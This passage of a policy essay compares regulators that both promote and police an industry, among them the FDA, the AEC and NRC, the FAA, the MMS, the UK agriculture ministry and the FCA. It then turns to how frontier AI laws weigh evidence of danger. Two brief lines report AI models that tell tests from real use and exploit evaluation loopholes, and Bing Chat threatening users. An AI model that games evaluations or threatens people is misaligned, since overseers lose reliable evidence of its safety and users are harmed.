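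Ministers could also raise the reward for detection, but only if they can see how much of it the agency does. A year without accidents may be due to careful inspectors or luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when nobody can measure a task and it competes with a measurable one, the only way to encourage it is to weaken the reward for the measurable task. In the example, cutting the reward for speed from 1 to 0.75 raises detection from 0.67 to 0.83 but halves effort on speed. Staff still have some reason to look for hazards because people do some work without extra pay.

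Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why commercial buyers often offer builders a bonus for finishing on time but homeowners seldom do, although delays can be very disruptive for them. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so the buyer can check their quality, whereas a homeowner can't easily measure a builder's care or the quality of their advice. If a bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to neglect these, the homeowner does better to pay a fixed price.

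Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker ones. They add that this isn't always possible, since any worker who produces goods can trade care for speed. An official who decides on applications can do the same. Lawmakers can separate the promotion of an industry from its supervision much more easily than they can separate the speed of a decision from the care taken over it.

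### Why public agencies neglect some of their goals

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies this theory to American federal agencies. He expects them to do too little about goals that are hard to measure and conflict with measurable ones. This can happen even if officials share the lawmakers' aims and the agency has not been captured by the companies it regulates. Replacing weak or corrupt officials may therefore change very little on its own.

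An agency could in principle solve the problem by finding better ways to measure the neglected goal, but Biber doubts that many will. His main example is the US Forest Service. In 1960 Congress told the Service to manage the national forests for recreation, grazing, water and wildlife as well as timber. Managers could count timber, and they judged field staff on meeting their quotas. Most recruits were foresters, whose training also emphasised timber. The Service was slow to collect information about its other goals, and it gave them much more weight only in the later 1980s and the 1990s. By then it had begun to hire people from other professions.

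Members of Congress from timber states were partly responsible, because they used their influence over the Service's budget to press for more logging, which in the model means a higher b₁. Biber accepts that if Congress is content with the result, the agency is following instructions. The public may still have reason to complain, because Congress promised something else in the statute.

The economists Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole, whom Biber cites, argue that agencies perform better when they have a focused mission. They reason that officials often work hard to build a reputation for ability. Outsiders can learn a good deal about an agency's staff from its results if it has one mission, but if it has several, they can't easily tell whether a bad result is due to poor ability or to attention spent elsewhere. Hard work then does less for officials' reputations, so they have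 less reason to work hard at any task.

Dewatripont and colleagues give a reason to expect an agency to perform weakly on both duties, while Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that it will do well on the measurable duty at the expense of the other.

### Scores for 144 American agencies

Carrigan compared 144 US federal agencies in *Structured to Fail?* (2012), a doctoral dissertation published as a book in 2017. Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office and the agencies together graded almost every federal programme. Part of each grade was a score from 0 to 100 for how far the programme achieved its goals, and Carrigan averaged these scores for each agency.

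The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work scored 47.9 on average, compared with 56.2 for the 95 with no regulatory programme and 63.3 for the 11 that only regulated. The combined agencies averaged 9 points less than all the others taken together. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for each agency's funding and either its political leaning or its parent department.

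Within the 38 combined agencies, regulatory programmes scored 49.0 and other programmes 48.2. These similar scores do not fit the common story that officials neglect safety to promote an industry. They fit the theory about careers better, because the staff seem to have done worse at everything. But the grades measure progress towards goals that an agency has set and can track. They would not show whether inspectors had overlooked a hazard for which nobody had set a goal, so Carrigan's result can't rule out the kind of neglect that Biber describes.

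The grades have other weaknesses. A review of the book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the executive branch was grading itself. The George W. Bush administration also gave higher grades to more conservative agencies. The difference was about 11 points for a political gap as wide as that between the Departments of Labor and the Interior, which is more than the apparent effect of combining duties. Carrigan's estimate allows for this, but a political pattern this strong is a reason to treat small differences between grades with caution.

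Carrigan also counted an agency as combined if it had one regulatory programme and one of any other kind, such as research or grants, so many of the 38 may never have promoted the industry they regulated. Carrigan could not rule out that politicians give several jobs to agencies whose work is difficult anyway. If politicians had been breaking up the worst performers, though, the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

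Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), bears more directly on dual mandates. It finds that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting positions towards the same people or companies. Staff who must both support and restrain the same target become unsure of the agency's priorities, which helps explain the weaker results. A regulator that also gives research grants to universities should therefore have less trouble than one that must both help and police the same firms.

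The evidence that staff are more uncertain in the combined agencies is fairly modest. In surveys from 2006 and 2008, 29 per cent of employees in these agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, against about 32 per cent elsewhere. According to a review of the book from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, this uncertainty accounts for only part of the weaker performance. The rest may come from political pressure or the work itself.

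### Drug approvals before a deadline

Drug regulation offers a more direct test of whether pressure for speed reduces the detection of hazards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review new medicines promptly and ensure that they are safe and effective. These duties correspond closely to speed and hazard detection in the model, although neither is a duty to promote the drug industry.

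Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees towards the cost of reviewing new drugs. By 2008 these fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent on reviews. In return for the fees, the FDA promises to decide on 90 per cent of applications within ten months, or within six months for priority drugs. Anyone can check whether it meets these deadlines, but a drug's dangers may take years to appear.

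In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs approved shortly before the deadline with all others approved from 1993 on. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if its maker later had to withdraw it or add a "black box" warning, the strongest that can appear on a label. They found such problems with 14 per cent of the drugs approved near the deadline and 3 per cent of the others.

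The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these figures. An official also pointed out that the agency approves most new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In July, Carpenter published a correction with the raw data and a 151-page memo. He admitted missing four or five warnings but maintained that the FDA's own records had missed many more. In the corrected figures, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had serious problems, compared with 5 per cent of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

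These percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. With so few cases, a handful of warnings can change the ratio between the groups substantially, and the correction reduced it from almost 5:1 to 3:1. The two sides in the dispute over dates probably classified the drugs differently, because only 88 of the 314 were in the near-deadline group, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark about most approvals.

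Even if the figures are right, the deadline may not be the cause. Reviewers may spend the longest on the most complicated drugs, and those drugs might have caused more problems no matter when the FDA approved them. A threefold difference that remained after the correction is still concerning, especially since the theory predicts it.

The study did not try to measure what patients gained from faster decisions. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. For someone with an otherwise untreatable illness, getting a drug 14 months sooner can matter more than the chance of a later safety warning. Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner could set no deadline and accept the delay, but that would be a poor rule for medicines.

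Psychiatric Times reports that Carpenter and colleagues recommended relying more on staff and less on deadlines, which they thought would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk. In the model, more staff would make both tasks easier, so reviewers could work faster while looking for hazards just as carefully. Deadlines only raise the reward for speed. But the fees complicate the comparison because they gave the FDA both money for reviewers and a timetable.

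### The case for keeping duties together

Some duties conflict in their aims but depend on the same knowledge. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets monetary policy and also supervises banks. After the financial crisis, its defenders argued that supervision gives it expertise and data that help it set monetary policy, as Carrigan recounts in the book version of *Structured to Fail?*. Critics replied that it might use monetary policy to protect struggling banks and so hide its own mistakes as a supervisor. Both sides could be right, since close contact with banks provides the data and also creates the temptation to protect them.

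Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, likewise find that combined missions can leave staff unsure of their goals but can also create synergies. Carrigan's dissertation concludes that combining duties is sometimes better than dividing them, despite the lower average scores of agencies that combine them, because the underlying work may require close coordination.

Giving the duties to separate agencies also doesn't remove the need to choose between them. Biber points out that it would be silly to have different agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land. They would have to coordinate constantly, or Congress would have to create another body to settle their disputes, and that body would face the same conflict. A single agency can at least make the trade-off itself, with experts from both sides on staff.

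The weakness of this argument is that outsiders may never learn what the agency gave up. When two agencies disagree, each has a reason to make its case to ministers, and journalists or courts can follow the dispute. Carrigan cites research suggesting that officials in separate agencies find it harder to depart quietly from what politicians want. A second agency can also sometimes catch a failure by the first.

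Supporters of combined duties have a stronger point about agencies with only one. An agency responsible only for safety may give no weight to the harm of restricting a safe product. Under the earlier rule for weighing two kinds of mistake, it would restrict a product on almost any evidence. Its staff also have personal reasons for caution, because the victims of a dangerous drug and their lawyers will know whom to blame for approving it, while patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it could have saved them. The harm from delay is also hard to measure, so the multitask model can predict too much caution as well as too little.

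This is a good reason to make a safety agency consider the cost of delay, but not to make it promote an industry. The FDA's duty to review drugs promptly serves patients without requiring anyone to judge the agency by the industry's profits. REACH likewise has separate committees for risk and for economic effects, so officials can consider both without anyone having to increase chemical sales. These examples don't answer the argument about shared expertise, though, because a separate agency may still know less about a technology than people who work with its developers every day.

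### Between merging and splitting

As a compromise between one agency and two, lawmakers can separate the duties inside a single agency. Carrigan found that internal separation helps staff know their priorities but makes it harder for them to share what they know. An agency that separates its inspectors from its promoters may therefore lose much of the benefit of having both.

Alternatively, lawmakers can let a second agency check the first on the goal it tends to neglect. Biber distinguishes agencies that can only comment on a decision from those that can block it. For example, American agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service to ensure that their projects do not drive endangered species to extinction, and citizens can sue to enforce this. A power to block does more to guarantee a minimum standard than a right to comment, but it brings more litigation and delay. A body that promotes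 AI or nuclear power could then keep its close contact with industry, provided that the second agency had enough expertise to challenge it.

Congress tried another method in 1970 with the National Environmental Policy Act. The law requires agencies to publish a detailed statement of the environmental effects of their major projects, and many agencies hired biologists and other specialists to write these statements. Some scholars credit the law with changing the outlook of the Army Corps of Engineers, which had been known for its devotion to building. Biber considers the overall evidence ambiguous. Some agencies kept their new specialists away from the main decisions or paid consultants to write the statements, sometimes after officials had already committed to a project. A safety unit inside a promotional agency could be excluded in the same way unless it joins the discussion early and its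 head has the power to delay a decision.

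## Agencies that promoted and policed the same industry

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) increasingly separated its safety reviewers from its promoters over 17 years before Congress split it in two. The British and US governments also changed the duties of three other agencies that both promoted and regulated an industry, each time after people had died. Britain has since given its financial regulator a growth objective that ranks below its protective ones.

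### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the US government's monopoly on nuclear technology. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) "to encourage widespread participation" in the peaceful use of atomic energy and to protect the public from radiation. The AEC also kept its older job of making nuclear weapons. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, Walker (2000), the official historian of the AEC's successor, calls these three functions in many respects "inseparable and incompatible", especially within one agency. Walker adds that the country had no immediate need for the electricity, and that politicians were in a hurry mainly because they feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would develop civilian reactors first.

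In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers knew much less about this type than about water-cooled reactors. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that it had too little information to be sure the plant could run there "without public hazard", but the commissioners granted a construction permit anyway.

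They could defend this because the law licensed reactors in two steps, and the company still had to answer the open safety questions before it could load fuel. The Supreme Court accepted the approach in 1961. But a regulator who allows construction first may later have to refuse an operating licence to a company that has already paid to build the reactor. The reactor started up in 1963, and part of its fuel melted in 1966 without injuring anyone.

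The AEC recognised the conflict early and tried to contain it. According to GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, the AEC set up a separate regulatory organisation in 1957, made it a directorate in 1961, moved its director to another town in 1963 and gave it its own budget from 1971. But the same commissioners still ran both promotion and regulation, and weapons and research dominated their time and budget. In hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories said they doubted its safety criteria for emergency cooling systems.

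Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), presents the split as a response to growing criticism of the conflict. The bill's other purpose was to bring energy research together in one agency, in the hope that the country could become self-sufficient in energy as early as 1984. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in January 1975, was largely the AEC's old regulatory division.

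Four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which found that some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. The agency was reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants it had already licensed. If a problem affected several plants, staff could label it "generic", and then no single plant had to solve it before getting a licence. The damaged reactor still had unresolved safety issues 13 months after it was licensed.

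In its *Commission Recommendations* (1979), the Kemeny Commission proposed replacing the five NRC commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency, whose primary mission by law would be safety. It also called for "a presumption in favor of the safety change" where costs did not clearly outweigh a safety improvement. Neither the precautionary principle nor the innovation principle includes such a rule for settling close cases.

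GAO called the NRC "complacent" in January 1980, but blamed weak leadership. The commissioners had set no measurable goals, and the agency relied heavily on power companies to find their own faults and deliberately kept some fines low. The two diagnoses are compatible, because Congress had moved the safety staff to a new agency but left the people, rules and habits much as they were.

Carter kept the NRC's five commissioners and gave their chairman more power. The NRC then required many expensive changes at existing plants, and the main complaint about it changed from leniency to strictness. It approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, though few companies wanted to build because demand had slowed and costs had risen sharply. In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, Congress ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that licensing must be efficient and must not "unnecessarily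 limit" civilian nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

This falls short of a duty to promote, since the NRC can still impose limits that safety requires. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 went further. It set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050, gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, and told it to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk. The following month Trump dismissed one of the commissioners. In the multitask model, these steps raise the reward for speed. The NRC is still a separate body, but that protects its safety work only as long as politicians don't put this kind of pressure on it.

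### The Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote and develop civil aeronautics, and to regulate air commerce in a way that promoted both its development and its safety. These duties often supported each other, because people avoid airlines that crash, but they conflicted when precautions were expensive. After a fire in 1988, accident investigators recommended smoke detectors and fire extinguishing systems in certain cargo holds, but the FAA decided that the benefits did not justify the cost.

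On 11 May 1996 a fire broke out in such a hold on ValuJet flight 592, which crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. It then emerged that FAA staff had suggested in February that the agency consider making the fast-growing airline prove again that it was fit to fly. Lunken, in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*, recalls that critics accused the FAA of letting cost-cutting affect safety. The transportation secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to re-examine the dual mandate.

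Congress acted that October. Section 401 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 104-264* (1996) has the title "Elimination of dual mandate" and made these changes:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| No ranking of aims | Safety and security are "the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| Regulate in a way that best promotes the development and safety of air commerce | Regulate in a way that best promotes safety |
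| "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" | "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics, including new aviation technology" |

The title overstates the change. Encouraging civil aviation remained among the matters that the FAA must consider, and one section still had the heading "Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce" (U.S. Code, 2011). Lawmakers had ranked the aims, but the negotiators from the two chambers explained in their report to the U.S. Congress that they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions. They wanted to address "any public perceptions" that promotion might conflict with safety. The FAA did learn the specific lesson about cargo fires, and in 1998 it ordered airlines to install fire detection and suppression in the holds.

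In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Its new software, MCAS, could push the plane's nose down automatically based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix. The agency, which had already warned pilots, left the plane in service and grounded it only after the second crash, when most other countries had done so.

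In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributed the crashes to Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and to "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they saw as the result of regulatory capture. They also found that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

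*House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (JURIST, 2020) lists "conflicted representation" among five main factors. The FAA had long delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees, so the company paid people who were supposed to represent its regulator. Congress left that system unchanged in 1996. The MAX case is good evidence that demoting a promotional duty is not enough, but it doesn't show that the duty was harmless, because part of it stayed in the law.

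The FAA's behaviour changed more after the 737 MAX crashes than it had after 1996. In late 2019 the agency took over Boeing's job of giving each new MAX its final certification. A December 2020 law gave it more control over company employees who act on its behalf. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited production to 38 planes a month. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing certify some planes again, and in October it raised the production limit to 42 a month.

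### The Minerals Management Service

US law on offshore drilling calls for "expeditious and orderly development, subject to environmental safeguards", which seems to rank safeguards above development. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which applied the law, had no founding statute. An interior secretary created it by order in 1982 to lease the seabed to oil companies, review drilling permits, inspect rigs and collect the government's revenue. By 2010 it had collected more than $200 billion, according to the Interior Department's *Secretary's Priority Message* (2010). The MMS could count its revenue but not the blowouts it had prevented, which makes it nearly a textbook case of the multitask model.

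In 2009 the MMS exempted BP's plan for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from detailed environmental review. On 20 April 2010 the well blew out, destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, killed 11 workers and spilled oil for 87 days. The presidential commission that investigated the spill found that the MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", as Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports.

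Critics also recalled a 2008 report by the department's inspector general. According to the Associated Press (2026), employees had accepted gifts from the energy companies they regulated, steered contracts to favoured clients, and had sex and used drugs with company staff. The scandal centred on an office that sold the government's share of oil and gas, so it is weaker evidence about rig inspections than it may seem.

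Within a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would give leasing, enforcement and revenue collection to separate bodies, according to the Interior Department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010). The revenue office became independent in 2010. From October 2011, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) handled leasing and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) policed the rigs. Congress never wrote this split into law. The presidential commission had put a safety agency completely separate from leasing at the top of its 15 recommendations, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

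Evidence on what the split achieved is mixed. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* found that it had little impact on how the staff responsible for the three missions worked together. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) concluded that BSEE's later restructuring had made limited progress and that the bureau still relied on investigation procedures from before the disaster. In 2017 GAO added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its list of high-risk government programmes.

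Other reviews were more favorable. A GAO witness told a congressional subcommittee that BSEE had made much progress overall since its formation, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*. Bailey's *Differing views on BSEE performance* (2017) describes a National Academy of Public Administration assessment that focused on the bureau's successes. The department also adopted stricter rules on well control and blowout preventers and made safety management systems mandatory, though another Interior secretary could have done the same without dividing the MMS.

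On 10 July 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, reversed most of the split. His order, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, merges BOEM and BSEE into one agency but keeps revenue collection separate. One reason given in the order is that reviews traced the disaster mainly to failures by companies rather than to how the MMS was organised. That reasoning omits the presidential commission's first recommendation. The argument about duplication is stronger, because the two bureaus already had offices in the same cities and Carrigan's finding suggests that dividing them brought few practical gains.

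The order also presents the merger as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance and critical minerals priorities". The department combined the duties before deciding how to separate them within the new agency. The new director has nine months to settle the agency's structure, including who has authority over safety enforcement, and a year to report on improvements to inspections.

Former investigators have warned that the merger could cause trouble for safety and environmental oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Senior Democrats have asked GAO to investigate (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Within a week, the new agency published a proposed notice for the first offshore lease sale of critical minerals (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals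 Lease Sale*). In August, the department proposed looser rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). The administration could have taken both steps with two separate bureaus, so neither is strong evidence about the merger's effects. Changes in inspections and penalties would be better evidence.

### Britain's agriculture ministry and BSE

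The Agriculture Act 1947 gave Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food a duty to promote farming, with the aim of "a stable and efficient agricultural industry". Under later food laws, the ministry shared responsibility with the health department for the safety of what farmers produced.

British government vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986. Agriculture ministry officials restricted information about it during the first half of 1987, partly out of concern for exports. In 1988 the ministry banned the cattle feed that was spreading the disease and ordered the slaughter of sick animals, and in 1989 the government banned the riskiest offal from human food. Despite these precautions, ministers kept telling the public that beef was safe. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a burger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the cameras.

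On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease, variant CJD, from BSE. The disease has killed 178 people in Britain. The announcement led to the European export ban that the Court of Justice upheld in 1998.

A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000 that the ministry had not had a policy of favouring farmers at consumers' expense and that the government had not lied, contrary to the usual story. Officials believed the risk to people was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist reaction. The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. Many slaughterhouses applied the offal ban carelessly because nobody explained that people's lives might depend on it. A dual mandate may therefore do harm even when officials are not trying to help the industry, if they treat public alarm as a danger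 in itself.

The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000. Its main objective was to protect public health and consumers, and it had no duty to support farming. The government abolished the agriculture ministry a year later, after a foot-and-mouth epidemic. The European Commission moved its scientific committees out of its industry and agriculture departments in 1997. In 2002 the EU created the European Food Safety Authority, which only gives advice.

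The new British agency discussed its policy in public, which the ministry had rarely done. It also supported relaxing a government ban that had kept almost all cattle over 30 months old out of the food supply since 1996, at great expense. In 2003 it advised that testing older cattle for BSE would protect people well enough, and ministers replaced the ban in 2005. This is one piece of evidence that a body responsible only for safety can give up a precaution.

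Separation also created problems. In 2010 the government moved responsibility for most food labelling and composition in England from the Food Standards Agency to the environment department. After horsemeat was discovered in beef products in 2013, the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that this division had caused confusion about who was in charge.

### A ranked mandate for financial regulation

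Britain's former financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority, had to take the country's competitive position into account. After the banking crisis of 2007–08, critics blamed "light touch" supervision. Parliament then left competitiveness out of the duties of the new Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which opened in 2013. The FCA's main objectives are to protect consumers, keep markets honest and promote competition in consumers' interests.

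The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 brought competitiveness back into financial regulation as a secondary objective. When the FCA pursues its main objectives, it must also, as far as reasonably possible, facilitate the British economy's international competitiveness and its medium- to long-term growth. Because this objective is secondary, the FCA may not sacrifice consumer protection to meet it.

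The FCA's behaviour changed within two years. In July 2024 it simplified the rules for listed companies, for example by dropping compulsory shareholder votes on many large transactions. It acknowledged that the new rules allowed greater risk. In March 2025 it abandoned a plan to name more of the firms it was investigating, after the industry and ministers objected.

In June 2025 a House of Lords committee on financial regulation reported that the FCA and the Bank of England's regulator were still too averse to risk, and that the cost of complying with their rules was holding back growth. But companies that listed under the lighter rules have had little time to fail, so the committee could judge the cost of compliance much more easily than the loss of protection.

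The secondary objective may not be the main cause of these changes, because ministers were pressing regulators to support growth at the same time. Ranking the objectives stops a regulator from putting growth above consumer protection, but doesn't specify how much protection is enough. An official can accept somewhat more risk, explain that consumers remain adequately protected, and still comply with the law.

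### Equal, ranked and separated aims

| Design | Examples | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal or unranked aims | AEC, 1954–74; FAA, 1958–96; MMS, 1982–2010; agriculture ministry, until 2000 | All took some precautions, but each approved, delayed or played down something that later damaged public trust |
| Ranked aims | FAA since 1996; FCA since 2023 | The FAA changed little until the MAX crashes; the FCA loosened some rules, and reviewers wanted more |
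| Separated bodies | NRC since 1975; BOEM and BSEE, 2011–26; Food Standards Agency since 2000 | The NRC kept old habits until Three Mile Island; the offshore split changed daily work little; the food agency worked more openly |

These designs overlap. The offshore drilling law made development "subject to" safeguards, so the MMS could count as an agency with ranked aims, and lawmakers have since told the NRC, a separate regulator, to consider the benefits of nuclear power. Both examples suggest that a regulator's budget, staff and political overseers can matter more than the wording of its aims.

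Separation seems to last longer when it is in a statute. The nuclear split has survived for more than 50 years, whereas one interior secretary ordered the offshore agency divided in 2010 and another reversed most of that division 16 years later. The Food Standards Agency was also more successful than the NRC in its early years, perhaps partly because it broke more clearly with how its predecessor worked.

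These comparisons are weak evidence because of how the cases came to attention. Critics objected to the AEC's conflicting duties, and disasters led to the inquiries into the FAA, the MMS and the agriculture ministry. Investigators looked for mistakes that fitted the disaster, and they could easily find warnings that the agency had ignored beforehand. Nobody collects the ignored warnings that had no consequences. A dual mandate can also coexist with a good safety record. US airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash, while the FAA still had a duty to encourage civil aviation.

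Reforms that follow a disaster also look better than they are. Suppose an agency has a 5 per cent chance of a major accident every year, whatever its mandate. After an accident, it has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through the next ten years without another. Politicians who reorganise it after the accident will probably be able to claim success, even if the reorganisation made no difference.

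Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies avoids part of this problem because it includes agencies that had no disaster, but it relies on programme grades rather than accidents. Reforms made without a new disaster to force them would make a fairer test. Norway, for example, moved offshore safety out of its petroleum directorate in 2004. Such reforms rarely lead to a public inquiry, so researchers have much less to study.

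## How frontier AI laws state the two aims

Congress and British ministers changed the duties of the aviation, offshore and food regulators after people died, and they could cite investigators' findings. Lawmakers have written the first rules for frontier AI without a comparable disaster, so they have had to decide how much evidence of danger is enough to justify imposing a duty on a developer.

### The argument over evidence

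*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI capabilities change quickly, but researchers need time to study their effects. Policymakers who act early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. More than 100 experts worked on the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and it recommends no particular policy.

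Evidence on AI-made media and software vulnerabilities is fairly solid, and criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in cyberattacks. The dilemma is worse for dangers that depend on future capabilities, where researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In the Wyhl case, a German court applied a similar standard to a nuclear power station.

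More testing may not settle whether a model is safe, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed before release, and a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Under a rule that requires proof of harm, the developer benefits because the missing evidence counts in favour of release.

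The case for acting early also depends on some of the damage being irreversible. Once an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, has been released, nobody can recall it. In the economic models of precaution, irreversible damage was a stronger reason for early action than uncertainty alone.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that the available evidence is skewed. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Researchers also study what they can measure, and a system produces reassuring data until it fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did in 1986 when it exploded after nine successful missions.

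The American policy analyst Adam Thierer gave the opposing view its name in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He argued that people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm, and that other problems should be dealt with as they arise. In 2019 Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin applied similar reasoning to AI in a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. They reasoned that most innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should clear the way for them and add safeguards where necessary.

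ITIF still holds this position. Its October 2025 *Comments to the European Commission Regarding the European Innovation Act* propose that the EU replace the precautionary principle with the innovation principle in its digital rules, and ideally write the innovation principle into the treaty. ITIF argues that measures against risk should rest on "concrete evidence of harm", and that precautionary rules raise compliance costs, delay products and leave consumers with fewer choices.

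Others doubt that anyone can estimate the risk. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object that there is no past data for calibrating the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants lawmakers to wait until they understand what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems.

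The judges in *Pfizer* required scientific support for the risk and ruled out "mere conjecture". The EU's test is therefore stricter than ITIF's description of precaution as acting "even when there is no evidence of harm". These critics are right, however, that a regulator who may act on any imaginable catastrophe can justify almost any restriction.

The best reply to Thierer, Castro and McLaughlin is that correcting mistakes later works only if someone can still correct them. If a downloadable model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, no later rule could undo the damage, so the usual reason for allowing a technology first would not apply. The two sides could therefore agree about most software and still disagree about whether to treat the most capable models the same way.

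Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco industry, and quote testimony to Congress from 1965 that resembles today's objections to AI rules. The comparison shows how companies can misuse a reasonable argument. It is less useful for judging the argument itself, because the US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and evidence for the worst AI harms is much thinner. Their other example, the ozone layer, is closer to frontier AI, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, which gave people a reason to look for it.

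### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues offer a way around part of the dispute by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on releasing a model is a substantive rule, and a duty to document its risks is a process rule. Limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone the ban, but it is also a good reason to introduce the duty, since the documents would supply some of the missing evidence.

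They list 15 process measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They don't expect companies to do all this voluntarily. Lawyers advise firms against writing down the dangers of their products, because an opponent may later use the documents in court.

Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that such duties are a burden by arguing that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. This is convincing for large companies but less so for small firms. They also address the objection that reports may lead to stricter rules later, answering that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

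A less discussed limit of this approach is that a report doesn't prevent an irreversible harm unless someone reads it in time, understands it and can act on it.

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed a law that consists mostly of process rules.

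### The EU's rules for the most capable models

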